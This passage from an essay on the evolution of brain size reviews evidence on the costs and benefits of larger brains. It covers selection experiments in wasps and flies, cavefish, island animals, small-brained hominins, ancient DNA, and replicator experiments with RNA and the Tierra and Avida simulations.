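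Large-headed wasps also died sooner than small-headed and unselected wasps, which lived about equally long. The large-headed lines had shorter bodies, which may explain part of this, since smaller wasps tend to die younger. An hour of training shortened the lives of the large-headed and unselected wasps but made no clear difference to the small-headed ones. The small-headed wasps did as well as the large-headed ones or better on everything the researchers measured.

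### Breeding for learning itself

Breeders can also select for learning directly, without selecting for brain size. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, used lines of *Nasonia* wasps from such an experiment. The wasps fed on fly pupae on blue or yellow paper for an hour, and a day later they chose between the two colours. The researchers used the fastest learners as mothers of the next generation in four lines and picked mothers at random in four others.

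Ten generations of selection raised the wasps' learning score from 23 to 34, on a scale from −100 to 100 where 0 means no learning. The brains of the better learners were no larger.

The improvement seemed to have few drawbacks. Fast learners had as much fat and as many eggs as other wasps, and were about the same size. Their memory over the following five days was no worse either.

The effect on lifespan is less clear. The fast learners' risk of dying at any given time was 22% higher, with a margin of error from 12% lower to 69% higher. Liefting and colleagues correctly report no significant difference, but the data are also consistent with a fairly serious effect.

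After Liefting and colleagues stopped selecting for better learning, they found one possible sign that it has a drawback. An ability with no drawbacks should on average stay the same without selection, whereas a steady decline would suggest that better learners were leaving fewer young. The researchers stopped selection in some lines and continued it in others once every six or seven generations. In generation 32, the lines no longer selected scored 16.6 points above the unselected wasps, and the occasionally selected lines scored 25.0 points above them. The researchers conclude that the ability was slowly declining and therefore has a small drawback.

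The gap between the two sets of lines doesn't prove that the ability declined. The lines with occasional selection had three more rounds of it before the test, so they may have improved while the others stayed the same. Scores vary too much between generations to compare generation 32 directly with generation 10. However, the lead of 16.6 points is larger than the 11 points the lines had gained by the end of regular selection, so the ability may still have declined.

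Experiments on fruit flies found clearer trade-offs. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* (Nepoux, Babin and colleagues, 2015) describes the main results. Mery and Kawecki found that better learning went with a poorer ability among larvae to compete for very scarce food. Burger and colleagues found a trade-off between learning and lifespan. Using the ability to learn can also harm a fly, because forming a long-term memory leaves it less able to withstand starvation.

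Nepoux and colleagues then looked for such trade-offs by crossing twelve inbred lines of flies in every combination and testing whether the genes that improved learning made flies worse at something else. They measured survival and growth on food with a tenth of the usual yeast, and survival after a bacterial infection. Learning varied between the lines, from 73% to 83% correct choices, but was not linked to any of the other traits.

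The study suggests that better learning need not always bring the same drawbacks, and that selection might produce better learners with fewer of them. It doesn't overturn the earlier results, though. The flies grew up on poor food, but good and bad learners did not compete with each other for it, and the experiment did not measure lifespan. With only twelve lines, a correlation also had to be nearly 0.6 to be statistically significant.

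### Plentiful food, few enemies and not much time

Nearly all these animals had more than enough to eat, which makes it hard to judge a theory about energy. The larval trade-off in flies appeared when food was very scarce, so well-fed wasps could have had a similar weakness without showing it. Plentiful food also hides any advantage a larger brain gives in finding it. The stream experiments can't show whether underfed guppies with large brains would do better than small-brained ones because they find more food, or worse because they need more and have to search longer in view of predators.

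Drawbacks are also easier to find in a laboratory than benefits. Researchers can measure a short life or a small brood in any laboratory, but the rewards of learning may not appear there. A wild *Nasonia* has to find fly pupae hidden in dung, corpses or birds' nests, while in the laboratory researchers give her the pupae. Even the guppies met only one kind of predator, and only as adults, so the experiment did not test the risks that young fish face.

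The experiments were also short. The guppies were tested after two to seven generations and the wasps after a few dozen at most, so breeders were largely reshuffling genetic variants already in the population. Strong selection for brain size alone favours variants that enlarge the brain, even if they have bad side effects. Selection in the wild would tend to remove those variants, and over thousands of generations new mutations might provide better ones. The drawbacks seen in the laboratory may therefore be larger than those that would remain after long evolution in the wild.

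A more direct experiment would let large-brained and small-brained guppies breed together for several generations in streams with and without predators, with food scarce in half the streams of each type. Genetic markers would show which kind of guppy left more descendants. This would measure overall fitness, whereas the experiments so far have measured its components separately.

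## Lineages whose brains became smaller

Breeders changed the brains of guppies within a few generations. Wild lineages have had far longer to evolve, and many now have smaller brains, or smaller brain regions, than their ancestors. That alone doesn't mean selection favoured the smaller brain, because a brain can also shrink without any benefit to the animal.

### Three explanations

Natural selection favours animals with less brain tissue if they lose little ability, because they use less energy and so leave more young.

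Relaxed selection occurs when selection stops maintaining a trait, which may then decay. A mutation that damages a fish's eyes is very harmful in a sunlit river but harmless in a dark cave, where it can spread by chance even if it brings the fish no benefit.

A smaller brain can also be a by-product of a smaller body. If the animals in a lineage become smaller over many generations, their brains will usually become lighter too, even if thinking matters as much to them as before.

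Comparing brain size with body weight tests the by-product explanation. If a brain is smaller than expected even for the new body weight, the smaller body can't be the whole cause. Economy and relaxed selection are harder to tell apart. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023) report in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* that eyes and pigment have dwindled in hundreds and probably thousands of cave lineages. So many cases can't be a coincidence, but either process could produce them, since both act wherever an organ has lost its use.

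Selection for saving energy is a more plausible explanation when the savings have been measured. A rapid loss also makes it more plausible, because decay through chance mutations is slow. Culver and colleagues complain that in most tests, researchers show that one process could have produced the loss without checking whether the other could have too.

### Blind fish in dark caves

The best-studied case is the Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, a small fish with sighted river populations and blind cave populations. The two forms can interbreed, which lets researchers trace the genes involved. Cavefish embryos start to grow eyes, but these break down by the fifth day of development, and skin grows over what is left (BrainFacts, *How the Blind Cavefish Lost Its Sight*, 2021). The optic tectum, a brain region that processes vision, is also smaller in cavefish.

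Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated that vision accounts for 15% of resting energy use in a 1 g fish of the river form and 5% in an 8.5 g fish. The share falls as the fish grows because the eyes and brain grow more slowly than the rest of the body. A young fish that is short of food would therefore gain most from being blind.

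Cavefish save energy in other ways too. In *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (2014), the same team made fish from both habitats swim at a fixed speed and measured how much oxygen they used. River fish used more during daytime hours, even when kept in constant darkness, while cavefish had no daily rhythm. When each form was kept in its natural light conditions, the cavefish used 27% less energy. This looks like selection for saving energy, though relaxed selection could also erase a daily rhythm in fish that live in constant darkness.

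It is less clear that cavefish are short of food. Charles Breder, who studied them in the wild, doubted that they were. Culver and colleagues reply that darkness makes food hard to find even where there is plenty. They also point out that the embryo's eye cells keep dividing and then die, so cavefish probably save little energy while the eyes are forming. Any large saving would come later, from not maintaining eyes.

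The South American cavefish *Eigenmannia* seems to support relaxed selection. It finds its way by producing an electric field, which can use up to a quarter of a fish's energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* reports that cave-dwelling *Eigenmannia* produce stronger fields, on average, than nearby surface-dwelling relatives. The researchers infer that the cavefish have enough food and that saving energy probably didn't drive the loss of their eyes. But even a fish short of food might benefit from keeping the electric sense it relies on while losing eyes it can't use.

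Chance alone could have blinded the Mexican fish, given enough time. In a small population, the probability that a harmless damaging mutation in a particular gene has completely replaced the working version after t generations is roughly

probability ≈ 1 − e^(−ut)

Here u is the rate at which such mutations arise, about 1 in 100,000 per generation in the estimates Culver and colleagues discuss. The most thorough study they cite dates the split between cave and river fish to 161,000 to 191,000 generations ago, which gives a probability of 80–85%. Another study suggests the split was only 20,000 years ago. At two generations a year, about the rate in laboratories, that would be 40,000 generations, which gives a probability of 33%.

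River fish that stray into the caves make chance a less likely explanation, because they keep bringing back working genes. In a model that Culver and colleagues describe, chance decay predominates only if the immigration rate is lower than the mutation rate. For a cave with 500 breeding fish, that means fewer than one newcomer every 200 generations. Selection predominates if the advantage of blindness is more than 48 times the immigration rate. In the same cave, a 1% advantage would be enough as long as no more than about one newcomer arrived every ten generations. Saving 5–15% of resting energy could plausibly give a fish that much of an advantage.

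Some genes may also have spread for another reason and damaged the eyes as a side effect. When researchers increased the activity of the gene *sonic hedgehog* in embryos, the fish grew more taste buds and their eyes degenerated. *Trade-offs in cavefish sensory capacity* points out that cavefish have more taste buds and larger olfactory bulbs than river fish. But smaller eyes alone don't seem to improve feeding. Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues crossed cavefish with river fish and found that hybrid larvae with smaller eyes were no better at catching prey in the dark (*Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, 2014).

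Culver and colleagues think selection and chance decay most likely both contributed, which seems a fair reading of the evidence. The fish lost one sense and some of the brain tissue that served it, but other senses improved, so they didn't necessarily become less intelligent.

### Islands with and without predators

*Myotragus balearicus* was a goat-like animal, about 50 cm tall at the shoulder, that lived on Majorca and Menorca. Its lineage had spent more than five million years there without mammalian carnivores, according to *Body Shape and Life Style of the Extinct Balearic Dormouse Hypnomys*, and it died out, probably because people arrived.

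Köhler and Moyà-Solà reported in 2004 that the brain of *Myotragus* was about half the expected size. Vincent, Souron and colleagues (2025), in *The brain endocast of the Canary Islands giant rats*, cite both this reduction of 45–50% and a more recent estimate of only 17%. The lower figure comes from comparing *Myotragus* with bovids (the family of cattle, sheep and goats) of the Late Miocene, which ended at about the time its ancestors were cut off from the mainland. Much of the reduction may therefore have occurred in its mainland ancestors, as Orgebin, van der Geer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Virtual endocast of the Late Miocene Hoplitomeryx matthei*.

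If both figures are right, most of the gap comes from growth in the brains of other bovids rather than shrinkage in the brain of *Myotragus*. *Myotragus* would then be a weaker example of shrinkage, but still a good example of a lineage whose brain selection didn't enlarge over five million years.

Orgebin and colleagues scanned two skulls of another island animal, a five-horned ruminant called *Hoplitomeryx matthei*. It lived in the Late Miocene on Gargano, now part of Italy but then an island. One animal weighed about 29 kg and had a brain of about 73 g. Its encephalization quotient, calculated with a formula for hoofed mammals, was 0.68, compared with 0.44 for *Myotragus*. A quotient of 0.68 is within the range for bovids, which were probably its closest relatives, so its brain had shrunk only a little, if at all. *Hoplitomeryx* had also kept the tissue that *Myotragus* lost in the olfactory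 bulbs and in the visual region at the back of the neocortex.

Orgebin and colleagues suggest that predators and competitors explain the difference. Gargano had a giant eagle, a giant barn owl and crocodiles, and several species of *Hoplitomeryx* competed with one another. On the Balearic Islands, *Myotragus* had few competitors or predators. The same explanation might fit a dwarf deer on Crete, which competed with close relatives and had a brain only 13–22% smaller than expected. The idea is sensible but, as Orgebin and colleagues acknowledge, largely untested. A handful of islands is also too few to separate the effect of predators from those of food and ancestry.

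Smaller bodies can't explain every case of brain reduction on islands, because some island animals became giants. The extinct rat *Canariomys bravoi* of Tenerife weighed about 1.5 kg, 14 times as much as its nearest living relative in Africa. Vincent and colleagues found that the giant rats of the Canary Islands had relatively small olfactory bulbs, perhaps because there were fewer predators to smell. Their study covered only three skulls, and an earlier study had found no difference in overall relative brain size.

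### When a smaller animal seems to have a bigger brain

Some dwarfed animals seem to have larger brains for their body size than their mainland relatives. The island fox (*Urocyon littoralis*), which lives on six of California's Channel Islands, is about two-thirds the size of the mainland grey fox. In *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox*, Schoenberger, Wang and Edmands (2025) measured the volume of 287 skulls by filling them with glass beads. Foxes from five of the islands had a higher encephalization quotient than grey foxes, but those from San Nicolas, the most remote island, had a lower one.

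The researchers conclude that a larger brain can be worth having even when selection favours a smaller body. But the quotient may mislead here, as it does with piglets. It uses an exponent of 2/3, while the exponent among the grey foxes was only 0.26. If a grey fox's body shrank by half and its brain shrank as the 0.26 exponent predicts, its quotient would rise by about a third without any selection on the brain.

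The fitted lines give a brain cavity of about 42 cm³ for a 5 kg grey fox and about 29 cm³ for a 2 kg island fox. Extending the grey fox line to 2 kg gives about 33 cm³, but that is well below the normal weight of grey foxes, and the lines for the two species don't differ significantly. Still, the comparison suggests that the island foxes' high quotient is mostly a by-product of their smaller bodies and doesn't show that selection favoured larger brains.

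Comparing the islands with each other is more informative, because their foxes belong to the same species. Schoenberger and colleagues attribute the smaller brains on San Nicolas to scarce resources. But San Miguel is a smaller island (38 km² compared with 59 km²), and its foxes have a higher quotient than those on San Nicolas. Domestication, which tends to shrink brains, doesn't explain the pattern well either. People probably carried foxes to all three southern islands, but only those on San Nicolas have relatively small brains.

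Birds are a better counter-example. In *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* (2018), Sayol, Downing and colleagues found that island birds tend to have larger brains for their body size than their mainland relatives. The increase seems to have occurred after the birds arrived, so the difference isn't just because large-brained species are better at settling on islands.

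Island life can therefore favour larger or smaller brains. A bird on a remote island can't easily fly elsewhere when food runs short, so it may have to find new foods, and learning helps with that. *Myotragus* couldn't leave its islands either, but it ate plants and had no large predators to avoid, so a larger brain may have been less useful to it. This explanation would fit the earlier finding that migratory birds have smaller brains than birds that stay for the winter, but nobody has tested it by comparing birds and mammals on the same islands.

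### Poor food and hard winters

Koalas have smaller and smoother brains than kangaroos, wallabies and other relatives, and their brains use less energy. The magazine Nautilus links this to their diet of eucalyptus leaves, which are poisonous and contain few nutrients. Koalas sleep up to 22 hours a day and rarely come down to the ground. The neuroscientist Ken Ashwell thinks this way of life requires little thinking, though he notes that nobody has formally tested koalas' cognition.

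The koala could have a small brain because its food provides too little energy for a larger one, or because an animal surrounded by its food has few problems to solve. We can't tell which matters more from its brain size alone, or from its long hours of sleep, since an animal on such a poor diet might need to rest however intelligent it was.

Seasonal changes in the brains of some small mammals are clearer evidence that selection can favour smaller brains that use less energy. In certain shrews, moles and stoats, the brain shrinks by up to 25% each autumn and regrows at least partly in spring, a cycle called Dehnel's phenomenon. The animals do worse on cognitive tests in winter, but they need less energy when food is hardest to find.

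Relaxed selection can't easily explain a loss that reverses every year, because it lets harmful mutations build up, and those wouldn't reverse in spring. Hunger alone doesn't explain the loss either, because starving animals lose very little brain mass and the shrews' brains start to shrink before the worst of the winter. The shrinkage happens within one animal's life, so the lineage has evolved the ability to lose brain tissue for a season rather than a smaller brain. That ability is hard to explain unless the tissue uses more energy than it is worth in winter.

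### Parasites and very small wasps

The most extreme losses are in animals that stopped moving. *Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives on crabs, has a brain as a larva and uses it to find a host and choose a place to attach. It then injects a mass of cells into the crab, leaving the brain behind, and these cells grow through the crab's body like roots. Its ancestors were free-living barnacles that kept their brains as adults.

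Other parasites, such as tapeworms, also had free-living ancestors and became simpler inside their hosts. Myxozoans, microscopic parasites descended from jellyfish-like animals, have lost many of the genes for building nerves. Clams and oysters aren't parasites, but they descend from snail-like animals with heads and no longer have heads.

Parasites that have lost their brains are often very numerous, so a lineage can flourish without one. It is less certain that the loss itself helped them. Selection for saving resources would remove a brain that a parasite no longer uses, but so would relaxed selection, in which mutations that damage the brain are no longer weeded out. We can't tell from parasites alone how much each contributed.

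The sea squirt is a poorer example, though people often say that it eats its own brain when it settles on a rock. It does digest much of its larval brain, but it then grows a new and larger one.

The wasp *Megaphragma* shows how far a brain can shrink along with the body. It is about 0.2 mm long, smaller than some single-celled organisms. Alexey Polilov reported in 2012 that most of its neurons lose their nuclei, the parts that hold the DNA, before the adult emerges. This lets more cells fit into the head. The adult lives for a few days, which may be why its neurons can work without nuclei. It can still fly and find the insect eggs in which it lays its own. The smaller body seems to have forced the brain to shrink, and selection preserved much of the wasp's ability by making each neuron smaller.

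### Small brains in the human family

Human brains have roughly tripled in size over the past three million years or so, from about 450 cm³ in early members of the human lineage such as *Australopithecus*. But not every branch of the lineage followed this trend.

*Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until perhaps 50,000 years ago. It stood about a metre tall, and its brain was a little over 400 cm³, about the size of a chimpanzee's. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago, when other human species already had much larger brains. Its skulls held brains of about 465 to 610 cm³.

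Orgebin and colleagues list *Homo floresiensis* among the island dwarfs with reduced relative brain size. As with *Myotragus*, how much its brain shrank depends on which species it descended from. If it descended from *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about twice as large, its brain shrank by about half. If it descended from an earlier and smaller species, its brain may have changed little. The same doubt applies to *Homo naledi*, which may have kept the small brain of its ancestors.

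Researchers also disagree about what these species could do. Excavators found stone tools in the same deposits as *Homo floresiensis*, and many archaeologists think this species made them. The team that studies *Homo naledi* claims that the species buried its dead deep in a cave, which would be remarkable for a species with such a small brain. Critics reply that the evidence doesn't rule out natural causes, such as sediment sliding or washing over the bodies. The tools are stronger evidence than the claimed burials that a small-brained human could do fairly complex things.

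Both species lived at the same time as larger-brained humans elsewhere, so having small brains didn't quickly lead to extinction. Both eventually died out, but so did the Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours.

### Have our own brains shrunk?

Anthropologists have long suspected that human brains are smaller now than they were at the end of the last ice age. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that the decline began only about 3,000 years ago. They fitted lines to the sizes of hundreds of fossil and modern skulls and looked for dates at which the trend changed. They suggested, based on research on ants, that people in large societies could share knowledge and divide up decisions, so each person did not need as large a brain.

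Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the same skulls in 2022 and found no such decline. They argued that too many of the skulls were modern and too few came from the period of the supposed change. In their analysis, human brain size had been stable for about 300,000 years. DeSilva's team replied in 2023 that other evidence also shows a decline over the past 10,000 years, but acknowledged that its timing and causes need more work.

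The evidence for dating the decline to 3,000 years ago therefore looks weak. A smaller decline over a longer time remains possible, but it would not by itself show that selection favoured smaller brains. People's bodies also became smaller after the ice age, and poor nutrition in childhood can reduce growth without any genetic change. The best way to settle this would be to collect larger samples of well-dated skulls from each region and measure body size from the same skeletons.

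### What ancient DNA adds

Genetic data can partly check the evidence from skulls. Researchers scan the DNA of many living people for variants associated with a trait, such as height or years of schooling, then add up their small effects to get a polygenic score. If people with certain variants leave more children, the average score will change over the generations.

The largest study of this kind is *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, which Akbari, Perry and colleagues published in April 2026. It covers 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. Migration is the main difficulty, because newcomers can change the average score without any selection. The researchers therefore tested whether knowing when people lived helped to predict their variants after accounting for how they were related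 to one another. Scores for height showed an extremely strong trend that disappeared once the researchers made this correction for ancestry.

After this correction, scores linked with intelligence test results still rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, scores for years of schooling by 0.63, and scores for household income by 1.12. Most of the rise took place more than about 2,000 years ago. Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on scores for brain volume, so their results don't support the idea that selection has recently been shrinking human brains, at least in this region, though the test could have missed a weak trend.

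Migration alone doesn't seem to explain the rise in the schooling score. The researchers found the rise again using variants identified in East Asians, whose population history is unrelated to that of ancient Europe. They also found it, though less clearly, using studies that compare members of the same family, which help separate the effects of a person's own genes from those of the home they grew up in.

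*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also reports a rising score for general cognition among 3,244 ancient people from the same part of the world. A separate score for DNA regions linked to language did not change. The two studies probably include many of the same people, so they are not fully independent.

The scores don't show that ancient people were less intelligent. They predict results in modern societies, and *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* warns that studies of intelligence measure performance shaped by Western education. For most of the period there were no schools, tests or salaries, so selection must have acted on something else. Many of the variants are also linked with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. Selection might have favoured them for their effects on the body, with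 any effect on thinking as a by-product.

The scores are also weak predictors for individuals. The variants in one large study explained about 5.2% of the differences in intelligence between people, according to *Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies*. Someone one standard deviation above average on such a score would be expected to do about 0.23 standard deviations above average on an intelligence test, or three to four IQ points. Scores based on one population often work poorly in others, so they can't be used to rank peoples by intelligence.

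Selection has also changed direction. In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues found that Icelanders with higher genetic scores for schooling had fewer children, and that the average score had fallen over the twentieth century. The variants linked with schooling still helped Icelanders stay in education. Akbari and colleagues cite this decline as the opposite of the long-term rise they detected.

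## Evolution of molecules and computer programs

Wild animals evolve under many pressures at once, so biologists usually have to infer what selection favoured from the outcome. With molecules and computer programs, researchers can set the rewards and watch whether selection adds or removes complexity. All they need is a replicator, something that multiplies by being copied and passes its mutations on to the copies.

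Replicating molecules and computer programs have no brains, so studying them can't show whether the benefits of intelligence outweigh its drawbacks. But researchers can use them to test the more general idea that evolution tends to produce more elaborate things if it has enough time. This idea often lies behind the claim that selection raises intelligence.

### RNA in a test tube

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genes are made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and an enzyme called replicase copies them. In nature, the RNA must carry the instructions for part of that enzyme and for the virus's protein coat. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) supplied purified replicase and the building blocks of RNA in a test tube, so the RNA no longer needed to carry either set of instructions.

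They added a little viral RNA, kept the tube at 35°C for 20 minutes, then moved 0.02 ml of the 0.25 ml mixture to a fresh tube with new enzyme and building blocks. They did this 74 times. After the first 13 rounds they shortened the wait to 15 minutes, and later to 10, 7 and 5. Molecules that copied faster made up more of each sample, so they came to dominate the later tubes.

After the fourth transfer, new RNA made in the tubes could no longer infect bacteria. By the ninth, shorter molecules had replaced the original, and by the 74th, the surviving molecule was 83% shorter than the original. According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, this molecule had lost all three genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises.

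The short molecule multiplied 15 times as fast as the original. The enzyme made new RNA from it at 2.6 times the rate by weight, and each molecule was only 17% as long:

2.6 / 0.17 ≈ 15

The molecule's shorter length therefore accounts for a sixfold gain, and the rest of the gain suggests that it also worked better with the enzyme. The original took about six minutes to reach full copying speed, while the short one took a minute and a half, a big advantage when a round lasts five minutes.

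Mills and colleagues acknowledge that they could have predicted the shrinkage, since extra length took time to copy and brought no benefit. But they measured the gain in speed, which is rarely possible for animals that have lost an organ. The loss made the replicator multiply 15 times faster, so relaxed selection alone can't explain it.

Selection in this system did not always shorten the molecule. When Spiegelman's group repeated the transfers with a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders copying, the RNA acquired three small mutations in 25 rounds and became more resistant to it.

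### Parasites in a simulated computer

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves and mutate. They compete for processor time, which stands in for energy, and for space in a memory that holds 60,000 instructions. When the memory is about 80% full, the system starts deleting programs. It usually deletes older programs and those that make many errors first.

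Ray wrote the first program himself, in 80 instructions. It finds the markers at its own beginning and end, and calculates its length from the distance between them. It then reserves a free block of memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time and releases the copy as a new program. Making each copy takes a little over 800 steps.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps of a run. One arose from a single mutation that made a marker in the middle of the program look like the marker for its end. The program therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only that part of itself, leaving out the copying code. The shortened copy could still multiply because programs in Tierra can run one another's code, so it used the copying code of an 80-instruction program if one lay close enough in memory.

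The short parasites multiplied faster than their hosts until hosts became scarce. Then many parasites had no copying code within reach, and their numbers fell until the hosts recovered. Some runs produced 79-instruction hosts that resisted the 45-instruction parasite, and later a 51-instruction parasite that got around this resistance.

Other hosts evolved a way to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying code, the code took over the parasite's processor and used it to copy the host. These hosts drove the parasites to extinction. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could copy themselves only when similar programs lay next to them, and 27-instruction cheats exploited these programs.

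This arms race mostly produced shorter programs. Ray had set up these communities to favour small size, but he could change that with one setting, which controlled how a program's length affected its processor time. If every program got the same amount, short ones had the advantage because they needed fewer steps to copy themselves. When longer programs got more time per instruction, programs usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000.

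In some runs, processor time was exactly proportional to program length, so the setting favoured neither long nor short programs. The programs stayed at around 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps. Then, within another million or two steps, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over. Ray had not seen these communities move on to much larger or smaller sizes. Longer programs can evidently spread without receiving a disproportionate share of processor time, but program length did not increase steadily.

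### A hard problem and easier ones

Tierra's settings could reward length but not any particular ability. Another system, Avida, can reward programs for solving problems. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how a complicated ability might evolve.

Programs in Avida use one unit of energy for every instruction they run. Each program receives energy in proportion to its length, so being long is not a handicap in itself, and it receives more if it solves logic problems. Solving the easiest of the nine problems doubles the energy a program receives, and solving the hardest, called EQU, multiplies it by 32. To solve EQU, a program must compare two strings of 32 binary digits and mark every position where they match.

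Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but solve none of the problems. The runs lasted almost 16,000 generations, based on how fast the first program copied itself.

| Problems that earned extra energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

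The populations that could earn energy only from EQU never evolved it, even though they tried more variants than the first group (an average of 21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million). They tried more because their programs tended to be shorter and reproduced faster. The 32-fold reward for EQU had no effect on these populations, because EQU was too many mutations away and none of the steps towards it were useful.

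The easier problems acted as stepping stones. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, the first program to solve EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Twenty-two of those 35 were also necessary for easier problems that the program could already solve. But no single easier problem was essential. For each of the eight, at least one population reached EQU from a program that couldn't solve that easier problem.

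Some of the steps were harmful at first. One mutation in the same population destroyed the ability to solve an easy problem and cut fitness by more than half, but the next mutation in that lineage produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, the program lost EQU. A lineage can therefore survive a brief drop in fitness by luck, although only two programs ever carried that harmful combination.

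This supports the point that selection can't favour a change in the brain for the sake of a distant benefit. A complex mental ability has to evolve from simpler ones that were mostly useful at the time. Without those stages, selection will probably favour animals that need less energy, however useful the finished ability would have been.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had biased the experiment by rewarding the easier problems. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, which is fair. The size of the rewards is a bigger limitation. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions. Running these once would add about 10% to the 189 units of energy that the original program used to copy itself, but would multiply the energy it received by 32. Few animals would gain anything like that from a slightly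 larger brain. Even with this reward, 27 of the 50 populations didn't evolve EQU in the time available.

Solving EQU is also not intelligence in the usual sense, because the program has the solution built in from birth. It is more like the animal with inborn habits in the berry example than the learner. Another Avida experiment, described in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, came closer to animal behaviour. Its programs evolved a way of counting their steps, which surprised the researchers because they hadn't set a task that called for it. They planned to study next whether more flexible counting could evolve.

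Arms races can also favour complexity. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* reports that complex traits evolved more readily in Avida when populations evolved in response to each other. In Tierra, however, rivalry mostly produced shorter programs, so an arms race doesn't by itself determine whether complexity rises or falls.

### When slower replicators win

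Longer and more complex programs offer more places for a mutation to do damage. If each instruction has a chance u of being wrong in the copy, a program of L instructions makes a perfect copy with probability

(1 − u)^L

In Tierra, u was typically between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 1,000. At the higher rate, a program of 80 instructions copies itself perfectly 92% of the time, one of 800 instructions 45% of the time, and one of 1,400 instructions 25% of the time. Two of Ray's communities died out soon after their programs had grown from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. He thought the programs had probably become too long to copy reliably.

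Some programs are better than others at working despite mutations, an ability called mutational robustness. It differs from individual robustness, which is the ability to survive changed or harsh conditions, and an animal could have one without the other.

Wilke and Adami (2003) explain in *Evolution of mutational robustness* why selection can favour robustness. Suppose a fast strain copies itself 1.5 times as often as a sturdy one. All offspring without mutations survive, but only 10% of the fast strain's mutated offspring do, compared with 20% of the sturdy strain's. A strain's growth is its copying speed multiplied by the share of its offspring that survive.

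| Offspring with a mutation | Growth of fast strain | Growth of sturdy strain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.37 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

With these numbers, the sturdy strain wins once more than about 91% of offspring carry a mutation.

Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, tested the idea with self-copying programs. They bred two populations from each of 40 ancestors, with one population mutating at four times the rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the low-mutation population ended up with a program that copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won at low rates, but in all 12 pairs the slower one won once the rate was high enough. In two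 pairs, the slower program won even though its rival was more than ten times as fast without mutations.

This result is called "survival of the flattest". On a landscape where height represents fitness, the fast programs sit on a narrow peak, where almost any mutation sends them down a steep slope. The slow ones sit on a lower but flatter hill, where most mutations make little difference. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* found signs of the same process in simulated networks with a high mutation rate, where lethal mutations became rarer over time and nearly harmless ones became more common.

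There was much less evidence from real organisms when Wilke and Adami reviewed it. RNA viruses mutate fast enough to be good candidates, but virologists had not clearly shown a slower strain beating a faster one for this reason. The main lesson for animals is that an elaborate ability can have a disadvantage beyond its energy use, because more mutations can break it. Selection can still preserve such an ability. In the Avida population described above, EQU lasted to the end of the run even though dozens of mutations could destroy it, because selection kept removing the programs that had lost it.

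### Small genomes in the open ocean

Ocean bacteria are a natural counterpart to Spiegelman's test tube. *Trophic Specialization Results in Genomic Reduction in Free-Living Marine Idiomarina Bacteria* puts the usual genome of a free-living bacterium at 3 to 6 million DNA letters. The genome of *Pelagibacter ubique* has about 1.3 million. This small genome has done little to limit its success, since it belongs to a group that makes up as much as a quarter of the plankton in the open ocean, according to *Nano-Sized and Filterable Bacteria and Archaea*.

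The usual explanation is genome streamlining, in which selection removes DNA that doesn't benefit the cell enough to justify the resources it uses. DNA contains nitrogen and phosphorus, which are scarce in much of the open ocean. *How mutualisms arise in phytoplankton communities* argues that a cell with less DNA, and fewer of the proteins it codes for, needs less of these nutrients. *Pelagibacter* has about 1,400 genes, yet it can make all 20 amino acids found in proteins.

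But a small genome isn't always a sign of streamlining. Many bacteria that live inside animals also have very few genes, but their populations are small, so slightly harmful gene losses can spread by chance. *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus* contrasts these bacteria with *Prochlorococcus*, a very common photosynthetic bacterium whose small genome it attributes to strong selection.

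Selection doesn't streamline the genomes of all ocean bacteria, even in similar water. *Genome-streamlined SAR202 bacteria are widely present and active in the euphotic ocean* classed only 70 of 392 genomes from the SAR202 group as streamlined, and the largest genomes were more than four times the size of the smallest. *Ecogenomics and functional biogeography of the Roseobacter group in the global oceans* found signs of streamlining in all six open-water clusters it examined in the *Roseobacter* group, but one genus seems to have gained DNA.

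### Leaving the work to neighbours

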